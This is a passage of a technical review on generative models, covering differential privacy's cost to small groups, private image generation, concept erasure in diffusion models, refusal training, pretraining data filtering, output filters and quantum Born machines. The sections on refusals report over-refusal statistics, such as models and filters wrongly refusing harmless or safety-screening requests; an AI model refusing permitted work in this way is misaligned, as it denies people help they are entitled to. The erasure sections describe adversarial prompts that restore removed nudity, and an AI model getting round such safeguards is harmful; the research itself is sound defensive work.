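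### Why small groups lose most

The effect on rare groups is easier to see in a table of counts than in a neural network. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with each diagnosis, after adding to each count a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−ε_DP·|x|). Adding or removing one patient changes one true count by 1, which changes the probability density of the published count by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP), so the table satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

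The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε_DP, or 2.8 at ε_DP = 0.5. That is 57% of a group of 5 people but only 0.06% of a group of 5,000.

Noise also creates false groups. A diagnosis that no patient has will show a count of 5 or more about 4% of the time, so a table with 1,000 unused diagnoses would contain about 41 false groups. If the hospital hid every count below 10, about 3 would remain, but it would also hide a real group of 5 patients 96% of the time. Trimming might also remove such a group.

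A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem, because removing five records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(5 × 0.5), or 12.2. If an image generator with this budget learns to draw foxes in 99% of training runs when its data include five fox photographs, it must also learn to draw them in at least 88% of runs when the data include none. Adding five photographs therefore cannot reliably determine whether the model draws foxes. With 5,000 photographs the factor is e^2500, which is so large that the limit has no practical effect.

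*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) measured how group sizes change in private synthetic data. One method, PrivBayes, narrowed the gap between large and small groups. PATE-GAN, a private GAN, widened it, and at a class imbalance of 0.1 it failed to learn one class at all, even with a large privacy budget. Another GAN had mixed effects. The distortions grew with stronger privacy and more unequal groups.

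The difference may arise because PrivBayes samples from noisy counts. Such methods must set negative counts to zero, which on average adds people to small and empty groups. The larger share that PrivBayes gives to small groups is therefore still an error, and the extra records may not resemble the real members.

FID can miss these errors. In *StraightDP* (2026), a baseline model had a slightly better FID than the paper's own private model (62.7 against 66.7), but its images were 3.5 times less useful for tasks that depend on the class label. Computing FID separately for each class reversed the ranking.

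### Fidelity at different budgets

Dockhorn and colleagues were the first to train diffusion models with differential privacy. On MNIST they reached FIDs of 61.9, 23.4 and 5.0 at privacy budgets (ε_DP) of 0.2, 1 and 10. The best earlier GAN in their comparison scored 56.2 at a budget of 1 and 13.0 at 10. They argue that diffusion suits private training because its loss is a simple squared error and its network can be smoother than a GAN's generator. Random sampling also corrects some of the errors from noisy training. At a budget of 1, one model scored 50.4 with a deterministic sampler and 34.2 with the random version of it.

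The best recent results without public data come from FETA-Pro, the method of *From Easy to Hard++* (2026). It first trains on noisy averages of many images and of their frequency features, then uses DP-SGD on individual images. Protecting the averages takes little noise because one image barely changes them. The table gives that paper's FIDs at ε_DP = 1 and ε_DP = 10.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
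|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN | 57.0 / 30.3 | 74.8 / 76.9 | 187.5 / 138.7 | 112.5 / 31.7 |
| Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model | 36.1 / 4.4 | 28.8 / 17.1 | 206.4 / 110.1 | 153.9 / 28.8 |
| FETA-Pro | 8.0 / 2.5 | 27.8 / 11.6 | 120.4 / 69.0 | 48.0 / 20.0 |

Private training now works well for handwritten digits but badly for colour photographs. Undefended diffusion models score around 3 on CIFAR-10. Privacy explains only part of the gap between those models and the diffusion models in this table, which are also small, with 3.8 million weights.

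GANs sometimes outperform diffusion models under differential privacy. At ε_DP = 1, the GAN beat Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) raised the DP-SGD noise in three kinds of model trained on MNIST. FID worsened least for the GAN, from 50 to 95, compared with 28 to 169 for the VAE and 67 to 183 for the diffusion model.

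### Borrowing from public data

Most of the improvement on photographs has come from using public images. A developer can train a model on them without noise and then use DP-SGD to adapt it to the private data. Because the model has already learned edges and textures from the public images, it can generate better images within the same privacy budget.

*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private methods under the same conditions. The results below are for ε_DP = 10. PrivImage selects public images that resemble the private ones and pre-trains on them.

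| Method | Public data | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 precision / recall | MNIST FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN | none | 138.7 | 0.67 / 0.01 | 30.3 |
| Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model | none | 110.1 | 0.59 / 0.04 | 4.4 |
| PrivImage | pre-training | 13.1 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Private Evolution | finished public model | 9.2 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 45.3 |

Without public data, the CIFAR-10 models had reasonable precision but almost no recall, so they had lost nearly all of the dataset's variety. Public data restored much of that variety.

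Large public models are harder to adapt. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. The FID was 12.9 without privacy. With privacy at ε_DP = 10, image quality collapsed and the FID rose to 384.3, because the noise swamped layers with small gradients. When they trained only the matrices with large gradients, which they chose privately, the FID was 24.6, still about twice the value without privacy.

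Private Evolution avoids training on the private data. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) describes the procedure. A public model generates a set of candidates, and each private record counts as a vote for the candidates nearest to it. The developer adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the candidates with the most votes, and has the public model generate variations on them, which become the candidates for the next round.

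The votes form a histogram, so the earlier arithmetic applies. Five fox photographs can contribute only a few votes, which the noise may hide, and they may split those votes among several candidates. Foxes are then likely to disappear from the selected set even if the public model generates them perfectly.

The original Private Evolution paper, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), assumes that the public model already has a reasonable chance of generating something close to the private data. This holds for CIFAR-10, where Private Evolution achieved an FID of 7.87 at a privacy budget of only 0.67. That was still the lowest FID in the comparison in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, October 2026). The assumption does not hold for MNIST. In the 2025 benchmark, classifiers trained on Private Evolution's digits recognised only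 32.7% of real ones, compared with 97.7% for Dockhorn and colleagues' model. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), which notes that Microsoft and Apple have adopted Private Evolution, proposes using simulators where no public model fits.

Standard tests probably make public data look more helpful than it would be in practice. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) pairs MNIST with EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters and digits, and CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. A hospital with scans of a rare tumour may have no similar public dataset. Choosing public data by comparing it with the private data also uses private information, so *DP-LDMs* (2023) adds noise to the FID it uses for this comparison.

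Public pre-training is also safe only if the public images need no protection. If a private photograph is also in the public set, noise added during fine-tuning does not hide it. Methods built on Stable Diffusion start from a model that Nasr and colleagues have shown to reproduce people's photographs.

Sometimes part of each private record can be treated as public. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats blurred versions of bedroom photographs as public and protects only the remaining detail. At ε_DP = 0.5, its model scored an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy. Ordinary DP-SGD at the same ε_DP produced badly discoloured images, but its privacy guarantee is stronger, because the blurred-photograph method doesn't protect anything visible in the blurred version.

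Cheng and colleagues tried to add less noise by using the noise that a diffusion sampler already produces, much as the noise in a quantum computer can help to hide its data. They replaced the neural network with a formula that averages the private images directly, so they could calculate how much each image affects a sampling step. If every step uses the whole dataset, generating a single recognisable CIFAR-10 image uses a privacy budget of about 200. They reduced this by using a small random subset for each image and finishing the sampling with a public model. Generating 50,000 images then used a budget of about 11, but the FID was 27.1, far worse than Private Evolution's.

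### What is provably hard

Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved a limit that does not depend on any particular model. According to *Privacy of synthetic data* (2021), they showed that no efficient private algorithm can, for every table of yes-or-no answers, produce synthetic records that approximately preserve all the two-way marginals, such as the share of patients who both smoke and have asthma. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

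A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs of columns, and an algorithm can easily publish a noisy share for each pair. But finding a set of artificial patient records that matches all of those shares at once may take impossibly long.

The theorem does not rule out slow algorithms, and *Private sampling* (2021) points to efficient ones that preserve most marginals instead of all of them, or that work for typical data instead of the worst case. The theorem also does not show that private generators must fail on photographs. Preserving only most marginals is a significant limitation for rare cases, however, because the marginals that an algorithm gets wrong could be the ones that describe a small group. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends this kind of hardness result from discrete to continuous data.

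Even with unlimited computing time, private synthetic data become less accurate as the number of columns grows. *Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (2024) cites algorithms whose error, measured by Wasserstein distance, shrinks roughly as (ε_DP·N)^(−1/d) for N records with d columns of values between 0 and 1, which is the best possible rate up to constant factors. For a million records at ε_DP = 1, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.001 with two columns and 0.25 with ten. Images have thousands of dimensions, so private image models depend on images having much simpler structure than their pixel count suggests.

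### Cheaper defences without a guarantee

Developers can also reduce memorisation without differential privacy. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and retrained their model. The number of training images it reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect for models such as Stable Diffusion, where extraction depended more strongly on duplication. Removing duplicates adds no noise and probably reduces fidelity only slightly, though it changes the proportions of the data if popular images really are more common.

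Training on corrupted images can also reduce overfitting, and filters can block outputs that match a training example. Cheng and colleagues point out that filters and similar changes reduce visible leaks but do not guarantee protection against every attack. A filter also leaves the memorised example in the weights, where an attacker with a copy of the model can look for it.

A weak attack is as misleading here as in tests with altered inputs. Cheng and colleagues ran an existing membership attack on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, and it succeeded at most 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. A stronger attack by Nasr and colleagues had identified most of the training images in similar models.

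Removing duplicates is useful even with differential privacy, because the guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same photograph appears 100 times and the privacy budget is 1 per record, the budget for that photograph is effectively 100, which is too large to protect it. Nasr and colleagues extracted images from Stable Diffusion most often when the training set contained at least 100 copies. A developer who does not remove duplicates would therefore lose just as much fidelity to the noise and still leave the most easily extracted images exposed.

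## Removing content from image and language models: intended change and collateral loss

Training with differential privacy aims to hide individual records but otherwise match the data. When developers instead remove a whole kind of content, such as nude images or working cyberattacks, they deliberately move the model away from the data, so its distance from the data no longer measures the collateral loss.

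### The target and the distance from it

Let P be the original distribution and S the set of outputs that the developer wants to remove. The target is P with S cut out and everything else scaled up to fill the gap:

P*(x) = P(x) / (1 − P(S)) outside S, and 0 inside S

The intended change is TV(P, P*), which equals P(S). The collateral loss is TV(P*, Q), the distance from the target P* to the developer's final model Q.

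Suppose S holds 2% of the probability, and the defence removes all of it along with 3 percentage points of harmless content. The intended change is 0.02. The lost harmless content made up 0.03/0.98 of the target, so the collateral loss is about 0.031. Comparing Q with P directly would give 0.05, which doesn't separate the intended change from the collateral loss.

The undefended model is 0.02 from the target in total variation, closer than the defended one. Total variation gives equal weight to a forbidden image and a missing harmless one, but few developers would consider them equally bad. Experimenters therefore have to report separately how often the model still produces S and how the rest of its output changed.

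Image and language models also have a different output distribution for each prompt, and the attacker chooses the prompt. Content that makes up 2% of all output may make up nearly all of the output for some prompts. Robustness therefore depends on the worst prompt an attacker can find, while collateral loss is an average over harmless prompts. On a harmless prompt, the original model produces almost none of the content to be removed, so the ideal defended model would behave almost exactly like the original, and any change counts as collateral loss.

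### Erasing a concept from an image model

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network, which uses those vectors to guide its noise predictions. Concept erasure fine-tunes one of the two. In a widely used method called ESD, the network learns to make this prediction whenever the prompt c asks for the concept:

u₀(x_t | ∅) − k · [u₀(x_t | c) − u₀(x_t | ∅)]

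Here u₀ is the original network's noise prediction and ∅ is an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the change that the concept's name makes to the prediction, which would normally steer the image towards the concept. With k = 1, the fine-tuned network's prediction shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

ESD works on ordinary prompts, but attackers can find other prompts that bring the erased concept back. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then attacked the resulting model and succeeded 73% of the time.

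The AdvUnlearn defence trains against prompts that restore the removed concept, using the same min-max method as for flows. This training alone lowered the attack's success rate to 43% but raised FID on ordinary captions from 18.18 to 26.48.

To limit this damage, Zhang and colleagues added a set of 243 prompts whose outputs the model should retain. Each is a request for a photo of some class of object, and a language model had removed any prompts related to the erased concept. Each training step uses five of these prompts and penalizes differences between the new and original noise predictions, so the penalty acts directly on collateral loss. The table shows its effect. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption (higher is better).

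| Method | Part trained | Retained prompts | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | denoiser | no | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| ESD with adversarial training | denoiser | no | 43.48% | 26.48 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 | – |
| ESD | text encoder | no | 3.52% | 59.10 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

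In training the denoiser, the retained prompts reversed most of the damage to FID but also most of the gain in robustness, so they mainly traded robustness for image quality. Training the text encoder instead gave a better trade-off. AdvUnlearn's FID was then only 1.16 worse than ordinary ESD's, and the attack succeeded less than a third as often. However, the CLIP score fell more than twice as far as with ESD, so the images followed their captions less closely. A faster version of AdvUnlearn cut the time per training step from 79 to 12 seconds, but the attack's success rate rose to 29%.

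Erasing narrower concepts reduces image quality less. When Zhang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 2% of the time and FID was 16.96, almost the same as the original model's. For churches, the figures were 6% and 18.06. A stronger attack succeeded 28% of the time for Van Gogh, 36% for churches and 39% for nudity.

### Newer methods and the damage to neighbouring concepts

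ESD specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that erased concepts come back so easily because the training target is badly chosen, and describes robust erasure without harm to other content as an unsolved problem.

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose the replacement explicitly. They pair each prompt that contains the concept with an "anchor" prompt that keeps the rest of the scene. For example, they pair a topless woman in a garden with a woman in a garden wearing a summer dress. They then fine-tune the text encoder until a discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sets of encodings. A second loss term keeps the anchors' encodings close to their original values. Training uses 250 pairs and takes about five seconds.

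The image generator does not change and receives only the encodings, which gives a bound:

R_c ≤ R_a + ½d

R_c and R_a are the probabilities that the concept appears in images made from concept prompts and anchor prompts, respectively. ½d is the largest gap, over a class of classifiers, between how often a classifier outputs "yes" for the two kinds of encoding. If anchor prompts produce the concept 0.1% of the time and no classifier in the class has a gap above 5 percentage points, concept prompts produce it at most 5.1% of the time. But R_c is an average over a distribution of prompts, and an attacker looks for the worst one, so robustness still has to be tested with attacks.

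The next table gives results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the average over three sets of adversarial prompts, and the CLIP scores are on a scale 100 times larger than in the previous table.

| Method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| SPM | 82.84% | 5.52 | 31.36 |
| ESD | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | 4.03% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
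| AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

These FIDs are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues'. SPM, which barely changes the model, scores 5.52 here but 17.48 in their test, so FID here is probably measured against the original model's images rather than photographs, which would make it a fairly direct measure of collateral change. The attack figures also come from different tests. AdvUnlearn's 1.38% is for ready-made prompts, whereas its 21% is for an attack optimised against the defended model. Attacks with full access to the model also had their lowest success rates against TEA.

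TEA is only slightly ahead of DES, a 2025 method that also fine-tunes the text encoder. There is still a trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving image quality, since more than 30% of attacks succeeded against every method with a lower (better) FID than TEA. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced attack success from 42.8% to 7.5% with an FID of 11.03, while DES reduced it to 24.9% with an FID of 8.87.

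FID on everyday captions can miss damage to content close to the erased concept. Farashah and colleagues used a perceptual distance to compare images from the original and defended models. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, the two models' images differed by 0.40 for Van Gogh's style and by 0.22 for other artists' styles. For TEA, the distances were 0.40 and 0.18. Some of this change may be harmless, because the distance also counts pictures that are different but equally good. However, the near-perfect FID that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same task did not reflect this change.

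As TEA erased more celebrities from an image model, the model got worse at depicting people it was supposed to keep. A recognition program identified 100 of these people in 89.8% of the original model's pictures of them, in 89.7% after TEA had erased one other celebrity, and in 82.6% after it had erased ten. A rival method, GLoCE, kept this rate closer to the original by adding a separate module for each erased person, but an attack with full access succeeded against GLoCE 38% of the time, compared with 4% for TEA.

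Other recent papers find similar collateral damage. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports that many erasure methods degrade styles they were not meant to affect. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the RECE method was slightly more robust than the paper's own method but damaged general concepts more.

### Refusals in language models

Developers of language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests instead of removing the underlying information. The main collateral loss is wrongful refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful. A refusal replaces the whole distribution of answers to that prompt. The total variation distance from the original model, averaged over harmless prompts, is therefore at least the increase in the refusal rate on those prompts.

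A model that robustly refuses a harmful prompt must also refuse reworded versions of it, so its refusals have to cover a region of prompts around each harmful one. It will also refuse any harmless prompts inside that region. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces wrongful refusals to cues in the harmful training prompts that also occur in harmless ones. Adding a general collection of harmless prompts to the training data still left many wrongful refusals. Using harmless prompts that contained the same cues, even far fewer of them, gave a much better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. AdvUnlearn might benefit from the same change to its retained prompts, because prompts for general object photos give little information about where the boundary of a concept lies.

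*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger kind of refusal training, which disables the model's existing refusal mechanism so that the model has to learn additional ones. The model could do this most simply by refusing everything, so a second loss term keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the base model's. As in AdvUnlearn, the relative weight of the two terms sets the trade-off between robustness and preserving normal behaviour.

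A model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse fewer harmless requests and also resist attacks better. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to explore unsafe possibilities in its reasoning and then recover before it answers. The paper reports fewer wrongful refusals than an earlier reasoning model, and more robustness to attack.

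*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation between wrongful refusals and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless test prompts but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. A trade-off could still exist within a single model. The 21 models differ in training data and ability, so they have different trade-off curves, and comparing them cannot show what happens when a developer strengthens one model's refusals.

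Wrongful refusals are still common in sensitive subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen 200 biological sequences, 100 standing in for toxins and 100 for harmless proteins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two groups more accurately, refusing 71 and 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Since the task was to help with safety screening, even the refusals on toxin stand-ins were arguably a loss.

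### Separating robustness training from preference training

Chatbots also go through preference training, which rewards the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. This can make answers less varied even if nobody trains the model against attacks. In the usual formulation, training raises a reward r(y) while a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting distribution Q₀. The best solution is

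Q(y) ∝ Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose two harmless answers are equally likely at first, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.25. After training, the higher-reward answer is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the other, whose share falls to under 2%.

If the reward is the same for all harmless answers and very low for answers in S, the formula gives the original distribution with S removed, which is the target. Removing harmful answers therefore does not have to reduce variety among the rest. Variety is lost when the reward ranks harmless answers against each other or scores some of them as harmful.

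A chatbot's repetitive answers are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training reduces variety. A fair test would train two models on the same data with the same rewards, add attacks for only one, and compare the variety of their answers to harmless prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of design to study refusals. It compares a base model, an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and a model trained on the same data with a modified update, so the difference between the last two isolates the effect of the modification. Direct measurements of how adversarial refusal training affects variety are hard to find.

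The usual tests of ability are a poor measure of collateral loss. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) checks for side effects with benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A model that gives the same correct answer every time it is asked a question scores perfectly on these. The paper also averages safety and wrongful refusals into one trade-off score. A model that answers no harmful requests but refuses 40% of harmless ones can get the same score as one that answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones.

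### Leaving the content out of the training data

A developer can also remove the content before training, so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training set. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps.

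O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, although the filter removed a lot of harmless text. In the final stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of documents, while a more careful classifier would have removed only 5.0%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the flagged documents were harmless, and the collateral loss in the training data was about 0.046. The benchmarks probably did not detect this loss because other documents cover much of the same material, and because factual tests are insensitive to small changes in a distribution.

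The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this weakness. But none of the defences withstood the strongest combination of attacks.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and the rest of biology as the content to keep. They varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% and trained a model at each setting, which gives a trade-off curve. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering documents did.

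The advantage grew with model size. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on the subjects they were meant to keep. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

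It is unclear how far these results extend. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, but no one had tested how well such filtering resists further training. The paper also describes an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a full version for trusted users.

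Filtering had a much smaller effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

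The timing of the filtering probably explains part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Withholding text can also keep a model from learning a fact, but it works less well on this skill, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same ability as finding one to repair. The target, S, overlaps so heavily with useful programming that a developer could not remove much more of it without harming ordinary coding.

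In Moonshot's comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The released model therefore still codes well, but the comparison does not measure the collateral loss from filtering, which would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

### Filters around the model

A separate filter leaves the model unchanged. An input filter blocks suspicious prompts, and an output filter blocks suspicious answers. If an output filter recognised S perfectly and the system drew a new answer after every rejection, users would receive exactly the target distribution, with no collateral loss. Wrongly rejecting harmless answers at random would also leave this distribution unchanged, because the replacements would come from the same distribution. In practice, filters make most of their mistakes on particular subjects, and many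 systems return a refusal instead of drawing a new answer.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that a language model with a filter called Jev answered 2.4% of harmful prompts, down from 73.2% without the filter. The filter also blocked 24 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which are designed to sound dangerous, whereas the model alone refused two. The harmful prompts came from fixed lists, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the filter.

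Even a low error rate can affect many users when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and a filter catches 97% of them but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. About a third of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

As with refusal training, examples of harmless content improve a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains filters on artificial examples based on written descriptions of forbidden and permitted topics. Including the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%. A likely reason is that the developer sets the filter's threshold by how many harmless requests it blocks, so a filter that recognises harmless requests better can be stricter with the rest.

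A filter outside the model can deny users much of what the model can still do. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 600 attempts. The provider's filter blocked 585 of them, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that it answered. Measuring only the model's distribution would show no collateral loss, so experimenters have to measure the whole system that users reach. The developer can correct such a filter without retraining the model, but the filter protects only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

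## How quantum generative models represent a distribution, and how well they do so undefended

The image and language models in the previous sections run on ordinary computers, and the best of them match their data closely without a defence. Undefended quantum generative models do much worse, and in several recent tests their samples were hardly better than random ones. Models like these have little fidelity to lose, which matters when measuring how much fidelity a defence removes.

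### Qubits, states and measurement

A qubit is a physical system with two basis states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Its general state is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the original state. A register of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, each of which changes the amplitudes linearly and keeps the total probability at 1.

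A state with a definite list of amplitudes is pure. If a device prepares the pure state |ψᵢ⟩ with probability pᵢ, its output is a mixed state, which physicists write as a density matrix:

ρ = Σ pᵢ |ψᵢ⟩⟨ψᵢ|

The diagonal entries of ρ are the probabilities of the measured strings.

### The Born machine

A Born machine uses these measurement probabilities as its model. A circuit U(θ) with adjustable angles θ acts on qubits that all start at 0, and the probability of the string x is

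q_θ(x) = |⟨x|U(θ)|0⟩|²

where ⟨x|U(θ)|0⟩ is the amplitude of x in the final state. Each run of the circuit gives one sample.

Suppose that two qubits represent the animal photographs of the earlier example, with 00 for a dog, 11 for a fox, and no meaning for 01 and 10. The first gate rotates the first qubit to cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩. The next gate, a controlled-NOT, flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1. The final state is

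cos(θ/2)|00⟩ + sin(θ/2)|11⟩

The machine draws a dog with probability cos²(θ/2), a fox with probability sin²(θ/2), and never a meaningless string. Setting θ to about 16° gives foxes the correct probability of 2%. The two qubits are now entangled, so neither has a pure state of its own. Without the controlled-NOT, the second qubit would stay at 0 and the machine would never draw a fox.

The device returns samples but not their probabilities, so developers usually train Born machines on a loss that needs only samples. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-regularized training of quantum circuit Born machines under a finite shot budget*, write as

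MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ come from the data, y and y′ come from the model, and k measures how similar two strings are and decreases as more bits differ. The loss is low when model samples resemble the data as much as they resemble each other.

### Quantum GANs, Boltzmann machines and diffusion

In a quantum GAN, the generator is a quantum circuit, and the discriminator can be a quantum circuit or an ordinary neural network. The generator's randomness comes from measurement, a random input, or both. In *Generative quantum learning of joint probability distribution functions*, Zhu, Johri and colleagues (2021) trained a quantum GAN and a Born machine on the daily returns of Apple and Microsoft shares, using up to eight qubits of IonQ's trapped-ion computers. They reported that both models tolerated hardware noise and needed 20 to 1,000 times fewer training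 iterations than equivalent classical models. This result is encouraging, but the distribution had only two variables.

A quantum Boltzmann machine assigns energies to states through a matrix H, and low-energy states are more probable. *Double-bracket quantum algorithms for thermal state preparation* (2026) gives the model as ρ = e^(−H)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training lowers the quantum relative entropy, the quantum counterpart of the KL divergence, between the target state and ρ. *Fundamentals of quantum Boltzmann machine learning with visible and hidden units* (2025) states that training is guaranteed to reach the best solution with a manageable number of samples when the model has no hidden units and the target is a quantum state. The obstacle is preparing ρ, which *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes as intractable on near-term hardware.

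Quantum diffusion gradually turns the training states into random ones and trains circuits to reverse the process step by step. The original version, from *Generative quantum machine learning via denoising diffusion probabilistic models* (2023), used random "scrambling" circuits for the forward process. Kwun, Zhang and Zhuang (2024), in *Mixed-State Quantum Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model*, replaced them with depolarising noise, which is easier to implement and which other researchers use as a defence. Denoising has to bring different noisy states closer together, but gates preserve the overlap between states, so the reverse circuits also measure one or more extra qubits (ancillas) at each step.

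### Vanishing gradients, and what trainable losses miss

Large circuits are hard to train because of barren plateaus, where the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Hirviniemi, Basheer and Cope (2026) point out in *Random Quantum Circuits as Seeds for Continuous Generative Models* that estimating a quantity to precision d takes about 1/d² runs of the circuit. If the gradient for n qubits is typically about 2^(−n/2), measuring it takes about 2ⁿ runs, which is roughly a million for 20 qubits and a trillion for 40. Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but Hirviniemi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary computers can train most of these circuits.

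*Trainability barriers and opportunities in quantum generative modeling* (Rudolph, Lerch and colleagues, 2023) shows that losses such as the KL divergence create barren plateaus, in addition to any caused by the circuit. The MMD can avoid them if its similarity function k emphasises correlations among a few bits, but then it cannot in general detect correlations among many bits.

Raj, Mathur and Perdomo-Ortiz (2026), in *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization*, measured the consequences. They trained thirteen quantum and classical models on strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones, a rule that involves every bit at once. These are some of their results for 30 bits:

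| Model | Trained on | MMD² × 1,000 | Valid samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | likelihood | 1.00 | 100% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine (classical) | likelihood | 1.04 | 15% |
| Classical network | MMD | 1.73 | 24% |
| IQP Born machine | MMD | 1.43 | 14% |
| Fermionic Born machine with a fixed number of ones | correlations | 1.03 | 100% |

About 14.4% of random 30-bit strings satisfy the rule, and the IQP machine's samples satisfied it no more often than that. The classical Boltzmann machine did almost as badly, even though its MMD loss was nearly the same as the transformer's. A low MMD is therefore poor evidence of fidelity for any model.

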